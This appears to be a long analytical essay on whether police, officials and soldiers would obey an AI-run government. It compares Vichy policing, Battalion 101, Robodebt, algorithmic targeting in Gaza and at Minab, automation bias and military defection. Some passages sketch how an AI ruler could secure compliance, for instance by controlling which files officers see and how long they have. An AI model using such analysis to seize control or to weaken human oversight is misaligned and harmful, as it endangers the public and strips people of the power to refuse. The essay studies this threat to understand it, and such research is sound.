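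Arrest rates varied by district. The police caught 27% of the foreign Jews on their lists in central Paris, 36% in the outer districts and 42% in the suburbs. In the third arrondissement, a central district, Joly (2021) counted 770 arrests from 2,675 cards. He thinks these gaps are partly explained by how policemen used their discretion, since some let people go and others were overzealous. Hennequin's circular contradicted an instruction from the day before, which had let children stay if a relative exempt from arrest remained at home. Several superintendents used this contradiction to release children to such relatives.

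This shirking was widespread enough to save many lives, but the operation still went ahead. The teams went out on time, the buses ran, and the police arrested another 1,200 people by the end of August. One gendarme came off a night's duty at the arena in tears and said that a second such night would drive him to madness or suicide. Like many of Milgram's volunteers, he obeyed while in distress. Officials higher up showed less reluctance. Klarsfeld reports that Tulard and two other senior officials repeatedly asked the Germans to deport the children as well.

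### France, the Netherlands and Denmark

Police compliance alone did not decide how many people died. If it had, France would have fared worst, and Griffioen and Zeller's figures in *The Netherlands* show that it did not. The table adds the usual estimates for Denmark.

| Country | Jews in the country | Killed | Deportees arrested by ordinary local police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 (74%) | 1 in 4 |
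| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 (38%) | 1 in 6 |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 (25%) | 2 in 3 |
| Denmark | about 7,500 | about 120 (under 2%) | Practically none |

In the Netherlands the German police began by posting call-up orders, which about half the recipients ignored. In early September 1942 they enlisted the regular Dutch police to make house-to-house arrests during the evening curfew. Within weeks the Dutch policemen had become so reluctant that the Germans replaced them with special units of Dutch National Socialists. Their reluctance got the regular police out of the work but did little for the people facing deportation. In October the Germans rounded up the men in the Jewish labour camps and their families, more than 12,000 people, and deported nearly all of them.

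Denmark kept its own elected government until August 1943, and that government refused to pass laws against Jews. After it resigned, senior civil servants ran the ministries. When the Germans tried to seize the country's Jews on the night of 1 October 1943, they used German police. A German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, had leaked the date to Danish politicians, and more than 7,000 people crossed to Sweden by boat, some with help from Danish policemen and coastguards. The Germans caught and deported about 470.

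Danish police therefore never faced the order that Hennequin's men received, and we can't know whether they would have obeyed it. The Germans evidently did not trust them, and in September 1944 they dissolved the force and sent about 2,000 of its members to concentration camps.

Administrative continuity cannot explain the differences between these countries, because all of them had it. Denmark had the most continuity and lost the fewest people. A police force that carries on as before is available to whoever directs it, and its actions then depend on the orders it receives.

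The stance of national leaders explains more. French bishops protested against the deportations, and the United States put pressure on Vichy. In early September 1942 Pétain and his prime minister, Pierre Laval, stopped large-scale arrests because they feared losing what support they had left. The Germans had set aside thirty trains for France that October and could not use any of them. Griffioen and Zeller conclude that Vichy first enabled the Germans to deport more people than they could have alone, and later held the number down. The French police carried out both policies. Dutch policemen had no national leader who could stop the arrests, since their cabinet had fled to London. In March 1942 Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief in the Netherlands, told the top official at the Dutch interior ministry that Jews were no longer his concern. The official objected in private and kept his post.

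Griffioen and Zeller put most weight on the degree of German control, which was a matter of authority more than manpower. EHRI gives about 4,700 German policemen in the Netherlands, 7,400 in France and 1,800 in Belgium, or 34, 23 and 27 per thousand Jews. Those ratios are too similar to explain Jewish death rates of 74%, 25% and 38%, although the German police in France had a much larger country to cover. The important difference was that Rauter had reorganised the Dutch police under his own command, while Oberg had to bargain with the French government.

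The chances of escape greatly affected whether Jews survived, but they explain little about why policemen obeyed. Danish Jews were a short boat ride from neutral Sweden. In Belgium, violent raids drove people into hiding early. In the Netherlands, the Germans issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then withdrew them one by one, and large networks for hiding people formed only in 1943, when most Dutch Jews had already been deported.

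The record in France and the Netherlands mostly supports the view that routine keeps police obeying. The mass arrests in France halted because politicians at the top, who needed public support, decided to halt them. In an AI-run chain of command, the AI would be at the top, and bishops or voters might have no influence over it.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could not tell themselves, as a Paris policeman could, that they were only making arrests. The historian Christopher Browning studied these roughly 500 Germans, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), using their testimony to prosecutors in the 1960s. On 13 July 1942, the same day Hennequin issued his circular, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów. He told them to set aside the Jewish men fit for work and to shoot the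 other Jews, including women and children. Visibly upset, he then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain off and protected the man. Ten or twelve more then stepped forward. Others got out of the shooting later, some by asking their sergeants for different work once it had begun and some by lingering in the houses they were supposed to be searching. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it in one of these ways. The rest continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

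Browning explains this chiefly by conformity. The men had only moments to think, and anyone who stepped out left an ugly job to his comrades. Those who stepped out usually said they were too weak for it, which spared the others any reproach. Deference to authority also played a part, though Trapp was not a commanding figure. He wept over his orders and let men off. If Browning is right that pressure from comrades mattered more than pressure from above, soldiers might carry out an AI's orders without much respect for the AI, so long as each expected the others to carry them out.

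Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) used much of the same testimony but concluded that the men killed because they thought it right. In his view, Germans had long learned from their culture that Jews were a mortal danger, and Trapp's offer proved that nobody had to shoot. He also cited the men's gratuitous cruelty, the photographs they took as mementoes, and the fact that some volunteered for later hunts for Jews in hiding. He did not accept what the men said in their own defence unless other evidence supported it.

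Browning replied in an afterword to a later edition that this rule excludes most of the testimony about shame and reluctance, and so nearly guarantees Goldhagen's conclusion. He added that Germans also murdered large numbers of disabled Germans, Poles and Soviet prisoners, which a special hatred of Jews cannot explain. The battalion also included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German political culture. The limited evidence suggests that they behaved like the rest.

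Browning has the stronger argument about sources, though he never denied that years of Nazi propaganda had made the victims easier to kill. How much we can learn from Józefów about an AI's soldiers depends on this dispute. If Goldhagen is right, the men obeyed because they agreed, and they would have been much less obedient to a ruler whose aims meant nothing to them. Paris offers some evidence against Goldhagen, though only for arrests, a milder act than killing. The Paris police arrested Jews in a country where Helmut Knochen, head of the German security police in France, judged in 1941 that anti-Jewish ideology would hardly take root. He proposed winning the French over with a share of confiscated property.

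### What happened to Germans who refused

At their trials after the war, many killers said that they would have been shot if they had refused. The historian David Kitterman tested this claim in *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), a study of Germans who declined to execute civilians or prisoners. He found no executions for refusal in 85 documented cases. More than half of the refusers suffered no penalty. Others were reprimanded, transferred or denied promotion, and a few were sent to the front. The harshest penalty went to Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant who was imprisoned in Buchenwald, apparently as much for telling his men that they had a right to refuse as for refusing himself.

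Cases like these come largely from court records, so Kitterman could have missed a man who was killed for refusing but whose death went unrecorded. But defence lawyers had a strong motive to find such a man, and they failed to produce a convincing example. The men at Józefów could not have known that no such example would be found, and people can fear execution even when there is no real danger of it. That excuse is weakest for them, though, because their own commander had just told them they could step out.

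The refusers Kitterman studied also belonged to the ruling nation. French policemen did not, and those who disobeyed took considerable risks; some died after deportation, according to Yad Vashem France. Kitterman's findings suggest that a government may tolerate quiet refusal when it has plenty of other men to use, which gives little reason to expect such refusal to stop the government.

### The office and the division of labour

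Weber thought that modern officials owe obedience to an office and its rules, and to the person in the office only within those rules. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) he added that an official who thinks an order wrong should object, but that if his superior insists, honour requires him to carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. An official who takes that view has no reason to stop work when the ruler changes, provided the change looks lawful. It looked lawful in France because a majority in parliament had voted Pétain his powers. Even so, Vichy did not rely on obedience to the office alone, and in August 1941 Pétain signed a decree requiring every civil servant to swear loyalty to him personally.

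Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) describes how existing departments, rather than a single agency, carried out the genocide, each doing something close to its normal work. One wrote definitions, another registered people, another transferred property, and another drew up timetables. The German railways charged the SS the one-way third-class fare for deportees, with children under ten at half price, and clerks calculated it the same way they did for holiday groups.

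The work of the Paris round-up was divided in the same way. Some people filed cards, others drove buses, and the policemen who delivered families to the arena did not know where the trains would take them. Milgram saw the same thing on a small scale in his experiments, where nearly everyone he gave a supporting role stayed to the end. Software can do some of the clerical work, as it did when Australia automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts.

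Hilberg's account fits the clerks better than the policemen who had to pull sick children out of bed while the neighbours wept. Even the clerks are an imperfect fit, because the cards they handled listed about 10,000 children, some 80% of them French, and Joly doubts that the clerks could have missed this (in a passage that APHG's *Une meurtrière mise en œuvre* reprints). At Józefów, each man walked to the forest beside the person he was going to shoot. The work was hardly divided, yet most of the men did it. Browning found that their commanders divided it afterwards. For much of the time, the battalion emptied ghettos and loaded trains, and left the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war. The men found this much easier to bear. Dividing the work may be less necessary for getting people to commit a first atrocity than for getting them to continue for a year.

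### Where the comparison breaks down

The occupiers were human, and the people under them knew roughly what they wanted. Vichy could bargain with Oberg because both sides had something to offer. French officials could also guess how long the Germans might stay, and Griffioen and Zeller think Germany's worsening position in the war made Vichy less cooperative. Police under an AI might find it harder to judge what their ruler would do next, or whether it would ever leave. That could make them more suspicious of its orders, or more resigned to them.

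The Germans also used terror, and they had an army to back it up. When workers in Amsterdam struck in February 1941 against the seizure of some 400 Jewish men, German police broke the strike by force, and the memory discouraged resistance for a long time. An AI with no machines to fight for it would have no such outside force, so a refusal that spread through the ranks would be far more dangerous to it than to Rauter.

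Finally, the Germans found people who shared their aims. The Vichy government was itself antisemitic and wrote its own laws against Jews. When the regular police in the Netherlands grew reluctant, Dutch National Socialists were ready to replace them. An AI might attract followers of its own, or hire men who didn't care what it wanted. If it could do neither, it would have to rely on the reluctant regulars. We don't know what the Dutch regulars would have done if Rauter had insisted, because he never had to.

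## What do officials, police and soldiers do when software names the target?

In 1942, clerks had to pull a card from a file by hand before the Paris police could knock on a door. Software now does much of that sorting. In several countries it also supplies the name of a person to bill, arrest or bomb, and an official, policeman or soldier decides whether to act on it. These people work in human chains of command and may disagree with the program's output. How often they do so gives some idea of how carefully officers would read orders written by an AI.

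The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. This differs from the obedience Milgram studied, because his participants heard the learner protest and knew something was wrong, whereas a person who trusts a faulty program may never find out. Soldiers and police can restrain a government only if some of them see a reason to refuse, so automation bias could weaken that restraint without making anyone more obedient.

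### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that an employer reported, often for a whole year. The department's program divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her income.

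Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claimed no benefit. From January to June she earned nothing and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which the program would average over 26 fortnights to get A$1,000 each. It would then count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight when she claimed. If that much income cancelled the benefit, she would have to repay 13 payments of A$500. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill would be A$7,150, although she owed nothing. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

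The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer followed up a mismatch by reading the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Officers handled about 20,000 such files a year. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff involvement as possible, and recipients had to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years before. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

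Some staff objected early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that officers were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her message, in which she called this fraud. In January 2017 she wrote to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, to say that Campbell was being misled. Nothing changed, and Taylor resigned that July, feeling she had no other option (The Canberra Times). Other frontline workers told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had known the debt recovery was illegal, and Johnson (2023) reports that they still feared repercussions. Taylor's messages are better evidence because she sent them at the time, while the anonymous workers wrote after the scheme had become a scandal, when it was easy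 to claim foresight.

Lawyers and senior officials also failed to stop the use of averaging. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that it might be unlawful. An official named Kimber drafted an email giving the same warning, but somebody toned it down. The proposal that went to cabinet falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Members of an appeals tribunal later ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. In August 2018 a law firm advised in draft that the method was unlawful, but nobody asked for a final version. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court.

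The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that public servants had colluded to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She singled out Taylor for praise. The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include genuine consultation with frontline staff and a process for answering their criticisms. The Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). Campbell committed 12 of these breaches, including an insufficient response to whistleblowers (The New Daily, 2024). In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on six people whom Holmes had referred to it. It found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four, including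 Campbell (Canberra Daily).

Robodebt is evidence of what happens when automation removes the point at which a junior official could say no. Under the old procedure, an officer who doubted a debt could decline to raise it. By 2017 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week, and Taylor's refusal to take part would not have stopped any of them. When the online system broke down, the department hired large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, and the scheme continued. The case is weak evidence about deference to a clever machine, because the program did simple division using a formula that humans had chosen.

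### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

Facial-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and lists the closest matches. A detective then has to decide whether any of them is the suspect. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reconstructed the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). The state police had run a blurry still from the shop's video through the software, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph as a match. They warned in their report, in bold capitals, that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest.

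A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. Nobody checked where he had been on the day of the theft. The police held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the still next to his face, and the detectives could see that it showed another man.

The line-up added almost no evidence beyond the software's match. This kind of software finds people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who then looks for a resemblance will probably see one. The same department made a similar mistake in February 2023, when it arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the woman police were looking for as pregnant.

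In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 American police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence. Most of those departments required officers to corroborate a match first. One police report described an unchecked result as a "100% match". The Post counted at least eight people who were wrongly arrested. The cases show that officers sometimes ignore a written warning printed above the result, but the rate is unknown because nobody records how often detectives reject a match.

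Detroit changed its rules in 2024 as part of a settlement with Williams. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. This is stricter than a warning because detectives must have other evidence before they make an arrest.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described a program called Lavender, which rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army approved its use for selecting targets after analysts checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% correct. If the same error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people on it had no real connection with an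 armed group.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure it belonged to a man. He checked dozens a day and felt he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. Arab News reports that Israel's targeting systems raised output from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions. But the officers and the army cannot both be right about how carefully analysts checked, and no outsider has examined the approval records. The officers are somewhat easier to believe because their accounts of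 their own conduct made them look bad.

They also gave reasons that had little to do with the quality of the software, such as commanders' repeated demands for more targets. One officer said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI leaves humans responsible for mistakes but makes it harder for them to feel responsible, which could make them more willing to use force.

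### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while another UN document gives a death toll of at least 168. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, planned its strikes with Maven, targeting software made by Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first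 24 hours.

Most of what is known about the error comes from a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The site had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Planners entered the old classification into Maven, which recommended the school as a target for the first day.

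The officials listed several reasons why nobody caught this. The White House wanted an overwhelming attack, which left little time to settle on targets. Maven cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians by about 90%, including a cut from ten people to one at Central Command. No one from those teams looked at the school, and the officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake.

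Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials made the same case to Semafor, blaming people who had given the system old information. Such errors also happen without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners' maps and databases put it somewhere else, and an intelligence officer who doubted the target failed to get the strike stopped. But without software, Central Command would have struggled to prepare so many targets so quickly, and a slower pace would have given someone more time to look at a picture of a playground and catch the error.

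The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) rightly cautions that no reporting so far shows that an AI decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human did so here, though EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings or said who approved the school as a target, how long that person spent on it, or which images were on the screen. The New York Times reported that targeting officers used a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show a school (NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*). That is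 hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the officers' picture was older or less clear, or somebody missed what was in it.

In both Australia and Minab, someone inside the organisation noticed the error years before it became public. Taylor took her warning to the head of her department, who did not heed it, while the analyst's remarks never got into the database that the planners used. The crew that launched the missiles had only coordinates and an approved order, and no reason to refuse.

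Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can compare far more records than a tired analyst can, so the change may well prevent another Minab. But staff now have more reason than they did in February to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence.

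### How far people defer in experiments

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI and then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives every officer a short course in AI might therefore increase overreliance at first. But the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

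Professionals with much more training can make the same mistake. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments read normal. Every pilot who got the warning shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. If memory works like this under pressure, an officer who says afterwards that he checked a target may believe it even if he didn't.

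There is less evidence about military commanders. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes work accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. They take the figure from other research, and no single rate is likely to hold for pilots, judges and generals. More usefully, they argue that commanders learn to judge situations through repeated practice, so an officer who has had AI recommendations since the academy may have no opinion of his own to set against them.

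People do not always defer more to machines than to other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants identical advice, attributed to an algorithm or to a human expert, and participants followed both about equally. In one of the experiments, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants who took the same test did not show this pattern, but they took it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm against families claiming childcare benefits. They may have learned from the scandal or simply been on their guard.

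### Judges, patrol officers and a false alarm

American judges do not always follow software that advises them on bail. They often see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss his trial or commit another crime if released. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider such scores when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges changed their practice markedly at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied another court, where judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When they did, 90% of the judges made worse predictions than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance, while the other 10% outperformed it.

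Police officers also ignore software when it gives them work they don't want. Plainfield, New Jersey, bought a program to predict where crimes would occur and direct patrols to those blocks. The Markup, an American news organisation, examined 23,631 of its predictions from 2018 and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. A police captain told its reporters that he didn't think the department had used the program much, if at all. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021) saw Los Angeles police drag their feet over similar tools. Officers thought they already knew where the crime was, and they resented systems that also let managers track them. This shirking worked because no one visibly suffered when a patrol car didn't visit a block.

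The best-known case of an officer refusing to believe a machine occurred in a Soviet bunker on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was supposed to report a confirmed attack up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm instead, because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov later told the BBC that nobody above him would have contradicted a report of an attack. He also said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, while he had a civilian education.

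Petrov's case shows that one person can stop a machine's error from going up the chain of command, even with only minutes to decide. It doesn't show how common such people are, and Petrov himself thought it was lucky that he had been on shift. People can also override a machine disastrously. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computer had correctly shown it climbing.

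### What separates deference from override

Lack of time explains some of this deference. An analyst with 20 seconds per name or a staff with 1,000 targets to prepare can do little except approve. But Detroit police accepted the software's match even though they had about ten months before Williams's arrest, while Petrov doubted his alarm with only minutes to decide. Workload probably matters more than available time. A detective with many theft cases is glad to close one, whereas Petrov had a single alarm to judge and gave it his whole attention.

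People also seem to follow the software when it saves them effort or supports what they already want to do. A match gives a detective a suspect, and the Gaza officers wanted targets after the attack of 7 October. A predicted hot spot, by contrast, adds to a patrol's work. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack and did not believe a display that contradicted them. If this is right, soldiers would check an AI's targets least carefully when they already feared or hated the people it named.

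Fear of blame can lead people to follow a recommendation or to check it more carefully. Alex Albright, an economist who studied the Kentucky courts, found that a recommendation to be lenient made judges about 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. She thinks it protected them from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that volunteers made fewer automation errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy. Officers have more reason to check a target closely before approving it if they will answer for a wrong death than if they will answer only for being late.

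People who overrode the machine correctly usually had information it lacked. Petrov knew what an attack ought to look like, and a compliance officer could telephone an employer. A government that wanted its people to check AI output would have to give them independent information like this and the time to use it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

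In an AI-run chain of command, the AI could decide how many files an officer received, what was in them and how long he had to review them. The people at the end of the chain would see even less. When the Detroit officers came to arrest Williams, they showed him a sheet of paper with his photograph and the words "felony warrant". Comparing the photograph with his face could only confirm that he was the man they had been sent to arrest.

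## When do soldiers refuse to act against crowds?

Unlike the Detroit officers, who could not tell that they were arresting the wrong man, soldiers ordered to fire on a demonstration can see who is in front of them and what the order means. If human forces would ever restrain an AI-run government, it would most likely be in this situation. Some armies have refused such orders, and others have obeyed them and killed thousands of people.

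### How often armies refuse, and what it changes

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. It counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

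Stephan and Chenoweth recorded defection by the security forces as a yes or no. They counted a yes only when there was a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out the government's orders, so a few deserters did not count. Neither did civil servants who stopped work. They report that defection made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed but had no significant effect on the success of violent ones.

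The figure of 46 multiplies the ratio of successes to failures, not the chance of success. Suppose that, without defection, one campaign succeeds for every two that fail, a 33% chance of success. Multiplying that ratio by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, or a 96% chance, which is nearly three times as high. The estimate rests on only 94 campaigns. According to a review in E-International Relations, Stephan and Chenoweth's 2011 book of the same title gives a more modest figure, with defections raising the probability of success by 60%. Nonviolent campaigns can also succeed without defections, which occurred in only about half of the successful ones.

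Defection may result from a campaign's coming victory as well as contribute to it. A soldier who expects the government to fall within days has good reason to stop shooting, whatever he thinks of the protesters. Peace Science Digest summarises research in which security forces "bandwagon" with whichever side they expect to win. Stephan and Chenoweth's coding can't separate cause from result, because it counts any defection up to the end of a campaign, whether it happened on the first day or the last. They acknowledge that, without the order of events, their results do not establish what caused what.

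Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied only cases in which a dictator needed his army. They found 40 episodes between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded the ruler's removal and the police could not contain it.

| What the army did | Episodes | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against the protesters | 19 | 12 |
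| Stayed in barracks or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

In these episodes, armies failed their rulers about as often as they shot at protesters for them. Of the 19 rulers whose armies fired, 12 still fell within a year, mostly under pressure from their own allies. But few rulers survived without an army that was willing to fire. Of the nine who lasted longer than a year, seven had one.

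If its army behaved like the ones in these studies, an AI-run government could not count on it to act against a mass protest. But the government might rarely need the army for this. Croissant and colleagues left out every protest that police, concessions or arrests had already dealt with, and Stephan and Chenoweth could not include campaigns that governments crushed early.

### What kind of disloyalty unarmed crowds produce

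Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns had no statistically significant effect on whether forces defected. They had expected unarmed protesters to win over more soldiers than armed rebels do.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think earlier research got mixed results partly because it treated all disloyalty as one thing. When they separated the kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, to criticise the government or voice support for the opposition, and to withdraw their support. Violent campaigns made desertion and changing sides more likely. They explain the difference by how each choice would affect a soldier. In a civil war he may die if he stays, and a rebel army can take him in. Facing an unarmed crowd, he is in little danger and has no other army to join, so the worst part of staying is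 having to hurt people. He can mostly avoid that by aiming high, arriving late or letting people through.

An AI-run government facing peaceful protest should therefore expect more soldiers to turn up and do little than to desert. Such shirking would be less dangerous to the government than a mutiny, though Dahl and colleagues also find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to bring about large-scale shifts of loyalty. Shirking is easier to hide than desertion, but it works only while nobody checks what each soldier does.

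### What Algerian soldiers expected of their army

Most evidence about soldiers' reasons comes from memoirs and trials that date from long after the event. The political scientist Sharan Grewal questioned Algerian soldiers while they were still waiting to learn whether they would have to shoot. In February 2019, Algerians began weekly marches, known as the Hirak, against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, whom a stroke had left almost fully paralysed. The army had dominated the country since independence. It had killed hundreds of people during riots in 1988, and its 1992 coup had led to a civil war that killed more than 200,000 people.

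Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, reached soldiers through Facebook because surveying them in person would have endangered his interviewers. From April 2019 to February 2020, he ran two advertisements for an academic survey about Algerian politics. One went to all 19 million Algerian users, and the other to the 1.8 million whom Facebook had classified as interested in the military. People who completed the survey could claim phone credit worth less than a dollar. Of the 18,744 who completed it, 3,993 said they were serving or had served in the military.

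People can falsely claim to be soldiers in an online survey, so Grewal asked whether a sergeant or a corporal ranks higher. Among self-described military personnel, 72% answered correctly, compared with 37% of civilians. He removed personnel who answered incorrectly or gave inconsistent answers elsewhere, such as lieutenants aged 18 or serving soldiers who said they were unemployed. That left 2,235 people: 680 soldiers, 1,073 non-commissioned officers, 412 junior officers and 70 senior officers.

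The respondents are not a representative sample. The poorest soldiers, who had no internet access, could not take part, and only a third of the sample was still serving. Grewal thinks the missing conscripts would have been even more in favor of restraint. That is plausible, but people willing to discuss repression in an online survey may also have been unusually critical of the government.

Grewal asked whether "the military" would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. Of those who answered, 73.5% thought it would refuse, 10.5% thought it would agree, and the rest were neutral. He worded the question this way partly to spare people from admitting to disobedience or cruelty. He also reasoned that soldiers decide based on what they expect other soldiers to do, so their expectations predict events better than their private wishes do.

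About 85% of the sample considered the protests completely nonviolent, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to expect restraint. The gap was about 35 points among senior officers. Grewal argues that officers who profit from a regime look for an excuse to defend it, and a violent crowd provides one. The figure for senior officers is uncertain, because if they saw the protests as the rest of the sample did, only about ten of the 70 noticed any violence. Officers who already wanted a crackdown may also have been more likely to see the protests as violent.

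The survey's experiment does not have this second problem. Before asking about repression, Grewal showed randomly chosen groups of about 330 people a short factual reminder, while a control group saw nothing. The reminders had these effects:

| Reminder | Effect on expecting restraint |
|---|---|
| Protesters chant that the army and the people are brothers | Up about 10 points among conscripts, down about 8 among volunteers |
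| The opposition wants democratic control of the armed forces | Down, but only among officers |
| Russia, the army's main arms supplier, is worried by the protests | Down about 7 points |
| The UN secretary-general supports a democratic transition | No effect |

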